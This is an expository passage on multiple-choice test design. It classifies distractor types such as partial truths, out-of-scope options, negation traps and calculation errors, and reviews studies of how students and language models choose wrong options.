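Test writers can produce partial truths systematically. *Programming with Data* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts concepts, relations between pairs of concepts, and longer chains of reasoning from textbooks and similar documents. To make a distractor, the software reverses a relation, swaps in a neighbouring concept or cuts a chain short. The result looks plausible at each step but doesn't fit the whole chain. For the burst pipe, the chain might run from the cold night to the freezing water, the expansion and the break. If the software stopped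 after the first step, it would offer "The temperature fell to −8°C" as a wrong answer to the question of why the pipe burst. It is debatable whether that answer is wrong, since the cold started the chain that led to the break.

### Hard cases

The cold night did cause the pipe to burst, and the passage mentions it. By the two tests, that option and the key are both correct. The key is better only because it is closer to the break and explains more. Test-takers are usually told to choose the best answer on items like this, but someone who chooses the cold has not misunderstood anything. The item writer can make the stem more specific ("What happened inside the pipe to make it burst?") or give partial credit.

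Options that are true but absent from the passage are also difficult. For example, frozen pipes often burst because pressure builds up in the water trapped between the ice and a closed tap. A plumber would be drawn to an option that gave this explanation, and it may explain what happened better than the key does. The option is out of scope if the stem begins "According to the passage". Otherwise, the item arguably has two correct answers because of the writer's mistake.

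Options can also be judged against what a writer in a particular period could have known, instead of against a passage. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can answer as a writer in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930 would have. One question is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, from the point of view of a 1924 radio textbook. The distractors include compact size and high sensitivity. Both are real advantages, but nobody had ferrite rod antennas until the 1940s, so the correct answer is "insufficient information". On a question about the title Philip V held before he became king of Spain, the correct answer is "Duke of Anjou" and "insufficient information" is a distractor. A model therefore can't do well by always choosing "insufficient information" or by never choosing it.

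Sometimes the text supports two incompatible answers. In an example from *RefusalBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline to answer when the supplied text is faulty, a witness tells the police that a car was blue and later swears in an affidavit that it was green. One sentence supports "blue" and the next conflicts with it. Calling "blue" a contradiction would mean trusting the affidavit over the first statement, and it isn't out of scope either. The correct answer is that the evidence conflicts, so an item without that option has no correct option.

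### Wording or plausibility?

A model might choose partial truths because they share words with the passage, which would make it more likely to pick "The indoor pipes are insulated" than an option about bad fitting. It might instead choose statements that sound plausible, whether or not they answer the question. Partial truths often sound plausible because they are mostly or entirely true. Both explanations predict the same choice on an ordinary item, so a tester has to change the item to tell them apart.

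| Change to the item | If the model matches words, it chooses the partial truth | If the model prefers what sounds plausible, it chooses the partial truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the partial truth so that it shares few words with the passage | Less often | About as often |
| Replace familiar names and facts with invented ones in the passage, stem and options | About as often | Less often |
| Remove the passage | Less often | At least as often |

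Suppose a model chooses the partial truth on 60 of 200 items. If the figure is 55 after the rewording and 25 after the change of names, familiarity explains most of the attraction and shared words explain little. If rewording alone lowers it to 25, the model is probably matching words. The two causes can also work together, and none of the changes isolates one cause perfectly. Rewording may make an option clumsy and so less plausible. Invented names remove only the plausibility that comes from knowing the facts, and a sentence about an invented town can still sound sensible.

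In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) show how to change the names carefully. They took 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote twelve questions for each. They then produced ten versions of every document with invented people, places, dates and numbers, using rules to keep totals correct and events in order. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names, all nine models they tested scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions. Familiarity clearly helps models answer, but these questions had no options, so they don't test whether familiarity draws models to partly true options in particular. A tester could check this by adding distractors to the same documents.

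Existing results give some support to each explanation. Chandak and colleagues found that models can answer many popular items without seeing the question, so something about the options themselves, apart from any match with a passage, makes some look better than others. But RoBERTa often chose STARC's unsupported D options without the passage and almost never with it, so plausibility mattered much less when the passage was present.

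### Chronologic's "partially valid" answers

*Chronologic* provides unusually direct evidence about near-misses, because people marked the strongest distractors before the models were tested. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts, including letters, diaries, newspapers, textbooks and novels. The correct answers nearly always come from these texts. Each question has three to seven distractors, some from other books of the period and some written by people or language models. Most options have a value of 1 (authentic) or 0 (wrong), but the editors gave 0.5 to distractors they judged partly valid.

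In one question, an American army engineer writing in 1861 about guns for coastal forts considers whether rifled guns would replace the new, larger smooth-bore ones. The benchmark has two authentic answers from the engineer's book. For the distractor that received 0.5, Claude Opus 5 wrote an argument that smooth-bore guns were still needed against armoured ships at short range. The editors thought this was close to what an American engineer would have believed in 1861, and the only possible giveaway they saw was how neatly it condensed the argument. They rejected another distractor because it predicted too confidently that rifled guns would eventually replace smooth-bore ones. The remaining two came from real texts of 1864 and 1873, but one was about attacking earthworks on land and the other used British terms for the guns.

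Underwood and colleagues then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare the answers in pairs and choose the one that better fitted the historical setting. From its choices they estimated a strength θ for each answer, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the judge prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

The authentic answers had strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, the partly valid distractor 1.34, and the other distractors −1.61, −2.33 and −3.12. By the formula, the judge would prefer the weaker authentic answer to the partly valid distractor about 51% of the time, and the partly valid distractor to the next-strongest one 95% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the distances between strengths are rough, but the order matches the editors' judgment.

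#### How often each kind of distractor won

Underwood and colleagues counted how often distractors won in two kinds of test, using 346 questions that included all those requiring a model to write a passage or a line of dialogue. Under likelihood scoring, a distractor wins if a model gives it a higher probability than it gives the authentic answer. In free generation, a distractor wins if the judge prefers it to the model's own answer, which may have been poor.

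| Kind of distractor | Won under likelihood scoring | Won in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Partially valid | 64% | 69% |
| Negation of the authentic answer | 17% | 44% |
| Written by a language model | 55% | 35% |
| From the same character | 23% | 33% |
| From the same book | 28% | 24% |
| Written by a person | 39% | 24% |
| From another real source | 37% | 20% |

Each figure covers only the questions that contain that kind of distractor, and several distractors can outscore the correct answer to the same question. The figures are therefore not shares of all errors, and the columns don't add up to 100%.

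Under likelihood scoring, models preferred the partly valid distractor to the authentic answer almost two thirds of the time, where chance would give half. The editors were evidently good at recognizing which distractors would be tempting. But partial validity may not be the only reason for the preference. Language models wrote most of these distractors, and models trained mainly on modern text may assign higher probability to modern prose than to prose from 1861. The fairest comparison is with other distractors written by language models, which were preferred to the authentic answer 55% of the time. The difference is nine percentage points, much smaller than the difference from distractors taken from real sources.

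In free generation the corresponding gap is 34 points (69% against 35%), but there the judge received a list of reasons for rejecting answers to each question. This list may have presented the faults of partly valid distractors as less serious. The judge's preferences also match human preferences only moderately well. In a check on 90 pairs of answers, weighted toward difficult cases, the judge agreed with human readers 68.9% of the time, while two readers agreed with each other 66.7% of the time.

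Results for the negated answers changed most between the two tests. A negated answer keeps most of the authentic wording, yet models rarely assigned it a higher probability than the original. This counts against the idea that shared words alone make an option attractive. Negated answers did better against the models' own answers, perhaps because they kept authentic style and detail that the models' answers lacked.

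Models are less easily misled when they can compare answers directly. Underwood and colleagues showed each model its own answers that had scored below 0.5, each paired with the authentic answer. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, chose the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time. Most of these low-scoring answers were probably less tempting than the partly valid distractors, so the result doesn't show how the models would do on the hardest pairs.

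"Partially valid" also differs somewhat from "partial truth". A *Chronologic* answer can be accurate throughout and still be wrong because no one in that setting would have put it that way. For a question about the soul after death, one distractor accurately summarizes Theosophy, a religious movement, but begins by attributing the ideas to "Theosophical doctrine", which a Theosophist writing for other Theosophists in 1903 would hardly have done. This near-miss fails on style. Other distractors for the same question become correct when the setting changes to a different religion. The results are therefore best read as evidence about near-misses, and they provide little evidence about true statements that answer another question.

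### "False" and "not given"

In the passage about the burst pipe, "The indoor pipes froze" is false, but "The kitchen tap was dripping" can't be judged true or false from the passage. The IELTS reading test labels such statements "true", "false" or "not given". Researchers who work on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text follows from another, call the same relations entailment, contradiction and neutral, and an out-of-scope option is neutral in this sense.

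A reader can call a statement false after finding one sentence that conflicts with it, but can call it "not given" only after checking that nothing in the text confirms or contradicts it. *Tree Matching Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2025) attributes the weaker results of its small, specialized models on neutral pairs partly to this difference. One of the models recognized 81% of contradictions and 79% of entailments, but only 65% of neutral pairs. Some neutral pairs also look much like entailments. "A person is at a park" normally entails "a person is outdoors", but the reverse pair is neutral because a person who is outdoors may not be at a park.

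The labels also depend on whether annotators assume that two statements are about the same thing. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, discuss a pair of sentences from a widely used training set, one about a black race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other about a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction because they had been instructed to assume that both sentences described the same scene. Without that assumption, the sentences could describe different scenes, and the label should be neutral.

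Models trained on such pairs learn to label unrelated text as contradictory. To measure this, Chen and colleagues matched factual claims with sentences from Wikipedia pages on other subjects. In one pair, the claim is that Wales has a large region rich in coal, and the sentence reports possible deposits of rare-earth elements. A model labelled the sentence a contradiction, although it has no bearing on coal.

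The researchers labelled 1,143 pairs by hand, 905 as neutral, 66 as contradictory, 37 as entailed and 135 as too ambiguous to classify. The results below exclude the ambiguous pairs. The counts of contradictions follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Model | Neutral pairs recognized | Pairs labelled contradictions | Of those, actual contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, trained on five datasets | 54% | 387 | 61 |
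| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, with eight examples in the prompt | 90% | 106 | 39 |

Chen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by including only pairs that an earlier model had labelled as entailment or contradiction, so these error rates are much higher than they would be on a random sample. Both models are also several generations old. But such a model, if used to classify distractors, would tend to label out-of-scope options as contradictions. Anyone relying on those labels would conclude that a test-taker had misread the text when the test-taker had actually gone beyond it.

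#### The wording of the "not given" option

A multiple-choice item can test this distinction only if "not given" is one of the options, and the wording of that option may matter. Noever and McKee gave models 675 unsolved problems on which "I don't know" was the only correct choice. Scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 68.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

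The paper prints a model's reasoning for four of the items, and in three of them the model dismissed "I don't know" on the grounds that it wasn't an answer. On an item about building a muon collider, it instead chose a statement about quantum entanglement, though its reasoning included the claim that the question didn't call for an explanation of how a collider works. A model trained to be helpful might avoid "I don't know" because it describes the test-taker. "The passage does not give this information" is a claim about the text, which a model can check like any other option. Comparing the two wordings on the same items would show how many of these errors come from the wording "I don't know".

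### How stored knowledge fills a gap in the text

Out-of-scope options often become correct when you add a missing premise. Suppose test takers read only that Marie lives in Lyon and flew to Oslo on Monday, and have to pick what must be true. "Marie left France" follows if the reader knows that Lyon is in France and Oslo isn't. Most test writers would allow that. "Marie flew over the North Sea" needs a premise about the route, which even a well-informed reader could only guess. Item writers need to decide how much background knowledge counts as part of understanding the text, and mark the options accordingly.

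When a passage about real people or places leaves out a premise, a language model may supply it from its extensive stored knowledge and answer as if the text contained it. If the premise is true, the answer will also be true, which makes the error hard to notice.

Invented names can help test whether models fill gaps in a text with stored knowledge, since a model can't have learned facts about a person who doesn't exist. Tighidet and colleagues included questions that their documents didn't answer, so the correct response was to decline. If models were filling the gaps from stored knowledge, they should decline more often on the versions with invented names. The researchers see a hint of this but no statistically significant overall pattern. The hint is faint, since on unanswerable reasoning questions four of the nine models did better with invented names and five did worse. The largest changes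 were in two small models from the same family, with OLMo-3 7B Instruct gaining 4.2 points and OLMo-3 7B Think losing 5.5.

Models also rarely repeated a real fact in place of the invented one. When they got a reasoning question wrong on an invented document, their answer matched the real-world answer 1.0% to 3.2% of the time. In those cases, however, the document contained the information needed to reach a different answer. A model might follow a text that conflicts with its stored knowledge and still use that knowledge when the text doesn't provide the answer.

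Multiple choice may reveal stored knowledge that free answers don't. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested models on facts such as who wrote a book or founded a company. Some small models could hardly ever produce the right name, but when the researchers compared the probabilities of the right name and a random wrong one, every model favoured the right name at least 50% of the time in every category. Guessing between two names would also give 50%, so the lowest scores are no evidence of knowledge. The higher scores suggest that a fact learned too weakly for a model to recall could still influence its choice in favour of an out-of-scope option. A tester can check for this by asking the question with the options but without the passage. If the model still favours the same option, it may be relying on what it learned in training, or the option may just sound better than the others.

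A more drastic approach is to train models that have few facts to draw on, which *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) does by anonymizing the training text. Without a passage to consult, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 3.8% of questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge, compared with 40.3% for a model trained on ordinary text. When the models had a passage, those trained on anonymized text were better at judging how likely they were to be right, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.091 instead of 0.128. This fits the idea that stored facts can make a model too sure of an answer the text doesn't support, although the experiment measured confidence in general and not the choice of out-of-scope options.

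A text that gives only part of an answer can lead to more errors than one that gives none of it. In a free-answer experiment, *CLADE* (2026) asked three models which disease a treatment was for and told them to reply that there wasn't enough information if the page didn't identify it. Some pages named the disease, some named only the family it belongs to, and some named neither. All three models declined less often when the page named only the family than when it named neither. Their typical error was to give the family as if it were the disease. With only 40 questions for each kind of page, the size of the effect is uncertain.

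The same gap in a text can produce different classes of error, depending on the question format. Suppose a page identifies a family of diseases but not the specific disease the question asks for. If the model writes its own answer and names the family, it has given a partial truth, because the page supports that answer but it isn't specific enough. If the item offers only individual diseases and a "not enough information" option, the model can't make that mistake. It has to choose "not enough information" or pick a disease the page doesn't support, which the tester will record as out of scope.

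## Contradictory options, negated questions and negation traps

A missed "not" can also lead to different classes of error, depending on where the word appears. Here is another invented passage:

*The ferry to Sorn carries foot passengers, bicycles and parcels. It does not carry cars. Dogs may travel unless the sea is rough.*

The table gives three questions about it and the option that a reader would probably choose after missing the negation. ("Unless" contains a negation because it means "if not".)

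| Where the negation is | Question | Key | Choice after missing the negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" in the passage | What happens to a visitor's car? | It stays on the mainland. | It crosses on the ferry. |
| "Not" in the stem | Which of these does the ferry NOT carry? | Cars | Bicycles |
| "Unless" in the passage | When can a dog travel? | When the sea is calm | When the sea is rough |

All three items are negation traps, but their wrong options have little in common. "It crosses on the ferry" directly contradicts the passage. "Bicycles", "parcels" and "foot passengers" are partial truths, because the ferry does carry them, but a negated stem turns every true option into a distractor. "When the sea is rough" reverses a restriction. A reader who skipped the "unless" clause might instead choose "in any weather", which applies a correct rule too broadly.

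Missing a negation can therefore lead someone to options in two of ESTBook's classes, direct contradiction and partial truth. To measure how often someone misses negations, a tester has to record whether a missed negation would lead to each option, as well as how the option relates to the text.

Readers also choose contradictory options for other reasons. Many ferries carry cars, so a reader might pick "It crosses on the ferry" from general knowledge. To check, a tester can reword the passage without "not", for example to "The crew turns cars away". If the reader still makes the mistake, the negation probably wasn't the cause.

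CondaQA, a set of 14,182 questions and answers from 2022, uses edits like this on a large scale. As Rezaei and Blanco (2025) explain in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, its makers took Wikipedia passages that contained negations and had workers edit each one in three ways: rewording the negation, removing it, and changing its scope, or the part of the sentence it applies to. (Adding "on Sundays" to "It does not carry cars" would change the scope.) UnifiedQA-v2-3B, an older question-answering model, answered correctly for both the original and the reworded passage on 72.8% of questions, but for both the original and the passage with a different scope on only 55.7%.

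Rezaei and Blanco also gave two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, extra training on negation. The models learned to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation, and to tell a real next sentence from a copy with a negation added or removed. Their accuracy on CondaQA rose by 1.8 to 9.1 percentage points.

### The case against negated stems

Most guides to test writing advise against negated stems. The Schreyer Institute's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Rules*, which reproduces a 1989 list by Haladyna and Downing, tells writers to word both stems and options positively. *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions* (Chiavaroli, 2017) reports that 31 of 35 textbook authors advised against negated stems, but that an estimated 10% to 20% of medical examinations contain them. Writers use them partly because it is easier to take three true statements from a textbook and make up one false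 one than to think of the three plausible wrong answers that an ordinary four-option item needs.

The main objection to negated questions is that they may measure careful reading instead of the intended knowledge. A medical student who knows the facts but overlooks "NOT" loses the mark, just like a student who doesn't know them. Negative wording also takes more effort to understand, which puts people working in a second language at a disadvantage. If an option also contains a negation, the reader has to work out a double negative.

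Negated items can also be too easy. Measurement Research Associates, a testing company, gives the example "Which of the following is NOT red?", with apples, pomegranates, pears and tomatoes as the options. A student who knows that pears are not red can answer correctly without knowing the colour of a pomegranate. Harasym, Doran and colleagues (1993) tested for this in *Negation in Stems of Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* by giving students the same options in two formats. In one, students picked the single false statement, and in the other they marked all the true ones. The researchers concluded that the negated format gave away answers, which raised scores and made the items less reliable.

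A missed "NOT" lowers scores and an easily spotted false statement raises them, which may be why studies of average difficulty disagree. In a 2007 exam that Chiavaroli analysed, 292 first-year medical students got 77.4% right on 41 negated items and 76.8% on 59 positive ones. In the previous year's exam, the figures were 57.1% and 72.0%. Chiavaroli calls the two exams' results similar, but the 15-point gap in the earlier exam is large. Neither exam tested the same content in both wordings, so the topics may explain the difference. *The Effective Use of Negative Stems and "All of the Above"* covers 545 items from one teacher's college science courses and finds no difference in difficulty or in how well the items separated strong students from weak ones.

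#### Strong candidates who miss the word

Chiavaroli describes a question from a licensing exam for optometrists that asked who was "LEAST likely to benefit" from tinted lenses outdoors. The correct answer was hemianopia, the loss of half the field of vision. Of the 72 candidates, 69% chose it, but they tended to have lower total scores than the rest (a correlation of −0.27). Another 17% chose retinitis pigmentosa, a disease of the retina, and they tended to have higher total scores (+0.27). Experts on the exam committee pointed out that tinted lenses are especially suitable for this disease. The strong candidates who chose it had apparently answered the question they would meet in practice, which is who needs the lenses.

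The word "least" probably made the slip harder to notice, because someone who misses it still finds a single answer, the patient who would benefit most. Someone who misses "NOT" in the ferry item finds three correct answers and so has a reason to reread the question.

Even so, strong students sometimes miss "NOT" too. Another item asked which statement about muscle injury was "NOT CORRECT". In each of two years, 77% of students chose the key, but choosing it barely correlated with total score (0.07 and 0.06). The best student in the second year got only this one of 100 questions wrong, evidently missing "NOT" despite the capital letters.

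This evidence is indirect. Chiavaroli picked these items because their results were odd, and inferred the cause without interviewing the candidates. Only about twelve people chose retinitis pigmentosa. The examples show that capable people probably do miss the negation, but they don't show how often.

#### When students need to know what to avoid

Defenders of negated stems reply that people sometimes need to know what not to do. A doctor has to know which drug not to give, and a technician has to know which switch not to touch. Chiavaroli notes that even guides that discourage negated stems often allow them for health and safety. The usual solution is to use professional terms, such as "Which of these drugs is contraindicated?" This tests the same knowledge without a "not" that a student can miss.

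This works for most items. The ferry question, for example, could become "Which of these must a visitor leave behind?" If a question has no natural positive wording, the writer can ask students to mark every true statement, as Harasym and colleagues recommend. The objection also doesn't apply when the tester wants to measure how well someone handles negation, as most of the experiments on language models do.

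### Models that repeat the original answer

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?" They built 105,048 pairs from six existing benchmarks, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means" for the negation, and kept about half for the final test. The questions cover general facts, reasoning from documents, and pictures. The models wrote their own answers rather than choosing from options.

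The researchers counted a repeat only if the model had answered the original question correctly. The table gives the averages.

| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% |
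| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% |

(Llama and OLMo can't process pictures, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks.)

When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city. On a multiple-choice test, repeating the original answer would correspond to choosing the distractor that would be correct if "not" were removed from the question.

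The rates may be higher than on ordinary exam items. Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but deliberately did not exclude unnatural ones. "What is not the capital of India?" has countless correct answers, and hardly anyone would ask it. A person might take the "not" for a misprint, and a model might respond similarly. A list of options makes such a question more natural, because the reader can see the task is to find the odd one out.

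#### Why the answer survives

The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, even though a model that is sure about Delhi might be expected to rule it out easily. The strength of this pattern varied between models. Models also tended towards particular answers on negated questions, and a model was especially likely to repeat the original answer if it was one of these.

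To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four of the open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. They found that adding "not" to a question about the capital of Spain makes some attention heads (the parts of a model that draw information from earlier words) contribute less to retrieving "Madrid". Other heads strengthen the general idea that the answer is a city, and some neurons then promote a default city, such as Paris. This default tends to be the same whatever the original answer was, so the process doesn't reliably exclude the answer that "not" rules out.

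When the model failed by repeating its answer under negation, the same changes occurred but were weaker. One head normally gave about 37% of its attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain". Under negation, this fell to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only to 17.2% when it repeated it. In the cases where the model had repeated its answer, the researchers blocked what the selected heads drew from those words, which left 94.9% of the answers unchanged. Doubling the changes in the selected neurons left 58.6% unchanged. The selected heads and neurons therefore affect the answer, but neither intervention corrected half of the failures.

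#### Training a larger correction

Their remedy, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, exaggerates the change that negation already causes. A model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which determines its probability. The training target is

target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores),

where β is at least 1. Suppose "Madrid" scores 10 and "Paris" 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. The scores have moved in the right direction, by −2 and +1, but "Madrid" is still ahead. With β = 2 the target scores are 6 and 8, so "Paris" leads by 2.

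The method uses the smallest β that puts some other answer ahead by a set fraction of the original lead, so a more confident original answer needs a larger correction. In this example the original lead was 4 and the fraction is one half, so the other answer must lead by 2. If "Madrid" had started on 8 and "Paris" on 7, the same changes would have put "Paris" far enough ahead without any exaggeration.

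Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B this way on one benchmark of general facts. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%, and on the other five benchmarks it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%. The model's average score on four tests of general ability fell only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7.

Their comparisons with other training methods show, however, that changing the answer is a low standard. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of suitable answers produced about as many changes, but the model learned to give a few stock replies. When the original answer was the model's most common one, fine-tuning reduced the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while the new method raised it to 40.2%. Even with the new method, the model repeated the original answer in most of these cases. Two other methods changed nearly every answer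 on the first benchmark, but only about half of the new answers were of the right kind.

### High sensitivity with low accuracy

A model can respond to nearly every negation and still get about half the questions wrong. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Language Models Process Negation*, using 648 pairs of unfinished sentences such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each pair, they compared the model's scores for two possible next words, one correct for the first sentence and the other for the second.

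Let D be the score of the word that fits the negated sentence minus the score of the word that fits the positive one. The researchers used two measures:

- A model is accurate on a negated sentence if D is above zero there.
- It is sensitive to the negation if D is higher on the negated sentence than on the positive one.

For example, suppose "bird" scores 5 points more than "dog" after "can fly", and 1 point more after "cannot fly". D rises from −5 to −1, so the model counts as sensitive. "Bird" goes from about 148 times as likely as "dog" to only 2.7 times as likely, but it is still more likely, so the model gives the wrong answer.

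Zhou and colleagues tested open models from six families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. Accuracy was 92% to 97% on positive sentences and 45% to 58% on negated ones, yet sensitivity was 95% to 98%. The high sensitivity rules out that the models simply ignored "not", although accuracy near 50% looks like guessing between two words.

The researchers traced many of the errors to attention in the models' later layers, which promotes words that often occur together, such as "fly" and "bird". When they disabled attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on negated sentences rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best layer for each model. About a third of the answers to negated sentences were still wrong, so late attention explains only some of the errors.

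The two studies give different accounts of how models get negation right. Zhou and colleagues found that the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B mostly represent the opposite of the negated idea, so that "not a gas" promotes "solid". They found signs of this in over 80% of examples, and signs of the model suppressing the negated idea in over 30%. Yoon and colleagues put more emphasis on suppression and on answers the model tends to favour. The difference may come partly from the questions, since "not a gas" has natural opposites that a model can represent, while "not the capital of Spain" allows any other city.

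A model unaffected by the word "not" and one that responds to it too weakly would choose the same distractor, so the chosen option alone doesn't show how sensitive a model is to negation. A tester can distinguish the two by comparing each model's option probabilities with and without "not" in the question.

### Negated questions with two options

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) built *NegVQA*, a set of 7,379 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They had GPT-4o insert a negation into existing questions, so that "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" They kept the original key and one original distractor as the options, and made the distractor the correct answer.

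This design allows at most two options. If exactly one option is right for the original question, all the others are right for the negated one, so a third option would give the negated question two correct answers. Items that ask for the "most" and "least" likely option can have more than two, since only one option ranks first and only one ranks last.

The researchers tested 20 models from seven families of open models, and accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. Guessing would give 50%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 negated questions, and most of their errors came from a lack of specialist knowledge.

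A simple calculation gives an idea of how often a model missed the negation. Let q be its accuracy on the original questions and h the share of negated questions on which it takes the negation into account. If it ignores the negation, it is right only when it would have got the original question wrong. Its accuracy on negated questions is then

h × q + (1 − h) × (1 − q).

The published figures for Qwen2-VL-72B give an h of about 0.77. By this estimate, the model answered about 23% of questions as if the negation were absent, assuming it was equally likely to do so on easy and hard questions.

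The formula also explains why a model that does better on the original questions can do worse on the negated ones. A model that always ignores negation scores 40% on the negated questions if it gets 60% of the originals right, but only 10% if it gets 90% right. Zhang and colleagues saw a hint of this in some model families, where accuracy on negated questions fell as models grew, then rose in the largest ones.

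### Negation in medical questions

Real exam questions give less tidy evidence. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) used the language model Qwen3-8B to turn each question and option into a list of numbers. Two small trained components then placed these in a shared space, and the system chose the option closest to the question. On 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it got 34.9% right when the question contained "except", "not", "false", "incorrect" or "least", and 48.7% on the rest.

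Mantha did not test the cause, but suggests that a true statement about a topic may be more similar to a question on that topic than a false one is. This is plausible for a system that works by similarity. However, a system that always chose a true statement would get almost every negated item wrong, and this one scored 34.9%, above the 25% expected from guessing. About a fifth of its training questions were negated, so it may have learned to correct partly for negation. The word search will also have picked up some ordinary questions, such as one about a patient who has "not" responded to treatment.

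Two versions that used smaller language models also had this gap, at 5 and 8 points instead of 14. The largest version was the best of the three on ordinary questions but the worst on negated ones. These results don't show how Qwen3-8B would do as a chatbot, because in this system it is never given a question together with its options.

Models that read the whole item don't always have this problem. *Harnessing advanced large language models in otolaryngology board examinations* reports that GPT-4 got 58.4% of negated questions right and 51.5% of the others. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also did better on negated questions, Claude 3 Haiku did worse, and most other models showed no significant difference. The negated and ordinary items were different questions, so the negated ones may have been easier. If false statements stand out to models as they did to the students in Harasym and colleagues'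 study, that advantage could hide some difficulty with the word "not".

### Do stronger models still fail?

The most recent models in these experiments are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and both often repeated their answers. None of these studies tested the more capable models now available. Stronger models tend to handle negation better, but with exceptions. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models that scored above 90% overall on reasoning problems generally handled negation well, while weaker models varied widely. However, GPT-4o, one of the strong models, scored at or below chance on some types of problem.

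A model that handles one form of negation may not handle another. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy for the same negation written as a prefix, such as "un-", and as the word "not". Items that use only "not" are therefore weak evidence of whether a model would overlook the "dis-" in "disappears".

High exam scores also don't show whether models handle negated questions well. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. The lowest-scoring model got 4.4% of its answers wrong. If a tenth of the questions were negated and all its errors fell on them, it would have failed 44% of the negated questions. Such a concentration is unlikely, but ruling it out requires separate scores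 for negated and ordinary questions.

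## Execution errors in quantitative questions

Under ESTBook's definitions, all three wrong prices for the coat are probably execution errors, even though in each case the student chose the wrong calculation and did the arithmetic correctly. A student who understood the discount but made a mistake dividing 60 by 0.75 would get the same label, though that student needs different help.

### The stages of a solution

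Tang and colleagues divide the work on a numerical question into three stages: modelling the problem, writing the equation and computing the result. A fourth stage, reporting what the question asked for, is worth adding because a student can do the first three correctly and still give the wrong number. The table shows all four stages for a variation on the coat item: how much did the buyer save on a coat that cost $60 after a 25% discount? The answer is $20.

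| Stage | Correct work | Example of an error | Answer after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the problem | The discount is 25% of the original price, p. | The student takes 25% of the sale price. | $15 |
| Write the equation | 0.75p = 60 | The student writes 0.25p = 60, so p is 240. | $180 |
| Compute | p = 60 / 0.75 = 80 | The student works out 60 / 0.75 as 90. | $30 |
| Report what was asked | 80 − 60 = 20 | The student gives the original price. | $80 |

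Set-up errors can be hard to tell from equation errors. A student who writes p = 60 + 0.25 × 60 may believe that the discount is a share of the sale price, or may know that it isn't but write the equation carelessly.

Tang and colleagues' class of execution errors can include errors from every row of the table, because it covers misused formulas as well as arithmetic slips. Their labelling software also assigns to this class any option that matches an intermediate result.

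These errors need different remedies. The student who answers $15 has to learn what the percentage is taken of, and a calculator would not correct that mistake. A calculator would help the student who got 90. The student who answers $80 can do all the mathematics but needs to reread the question. A language model's errors also need different remedies, since a calculator will solve whatever equation the model gives it, right or wrong.

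### Buggy procedures

A wrong calculation can also follow a rule. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, describe a computer system that represents a student's arithmetic as a procedure with faulty steps, or bugs. The student carries out this procedure correctly, so the wrong answer is exactly what the procedure should produce. One such bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top:

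| Problem | Correct answer | Answer with the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 |
| 80 − 46 | 34 | 46 |
| 304 − 126 | 178 | 222 |

The first problem can't reveal the bug because it requires no borrowing. The third reveals an error but not which one. A student who borrows correctly but copies down the bottom digit whenever the top digit is 0 would also answer 46. That student would get 52 − 17 right, so a tester needs both problems to tell the two bugs apart. Brown and Burton used their system to generate tests that would separate bugs, to judge how well existing exams did so, and to diagnose 1,300 school students.

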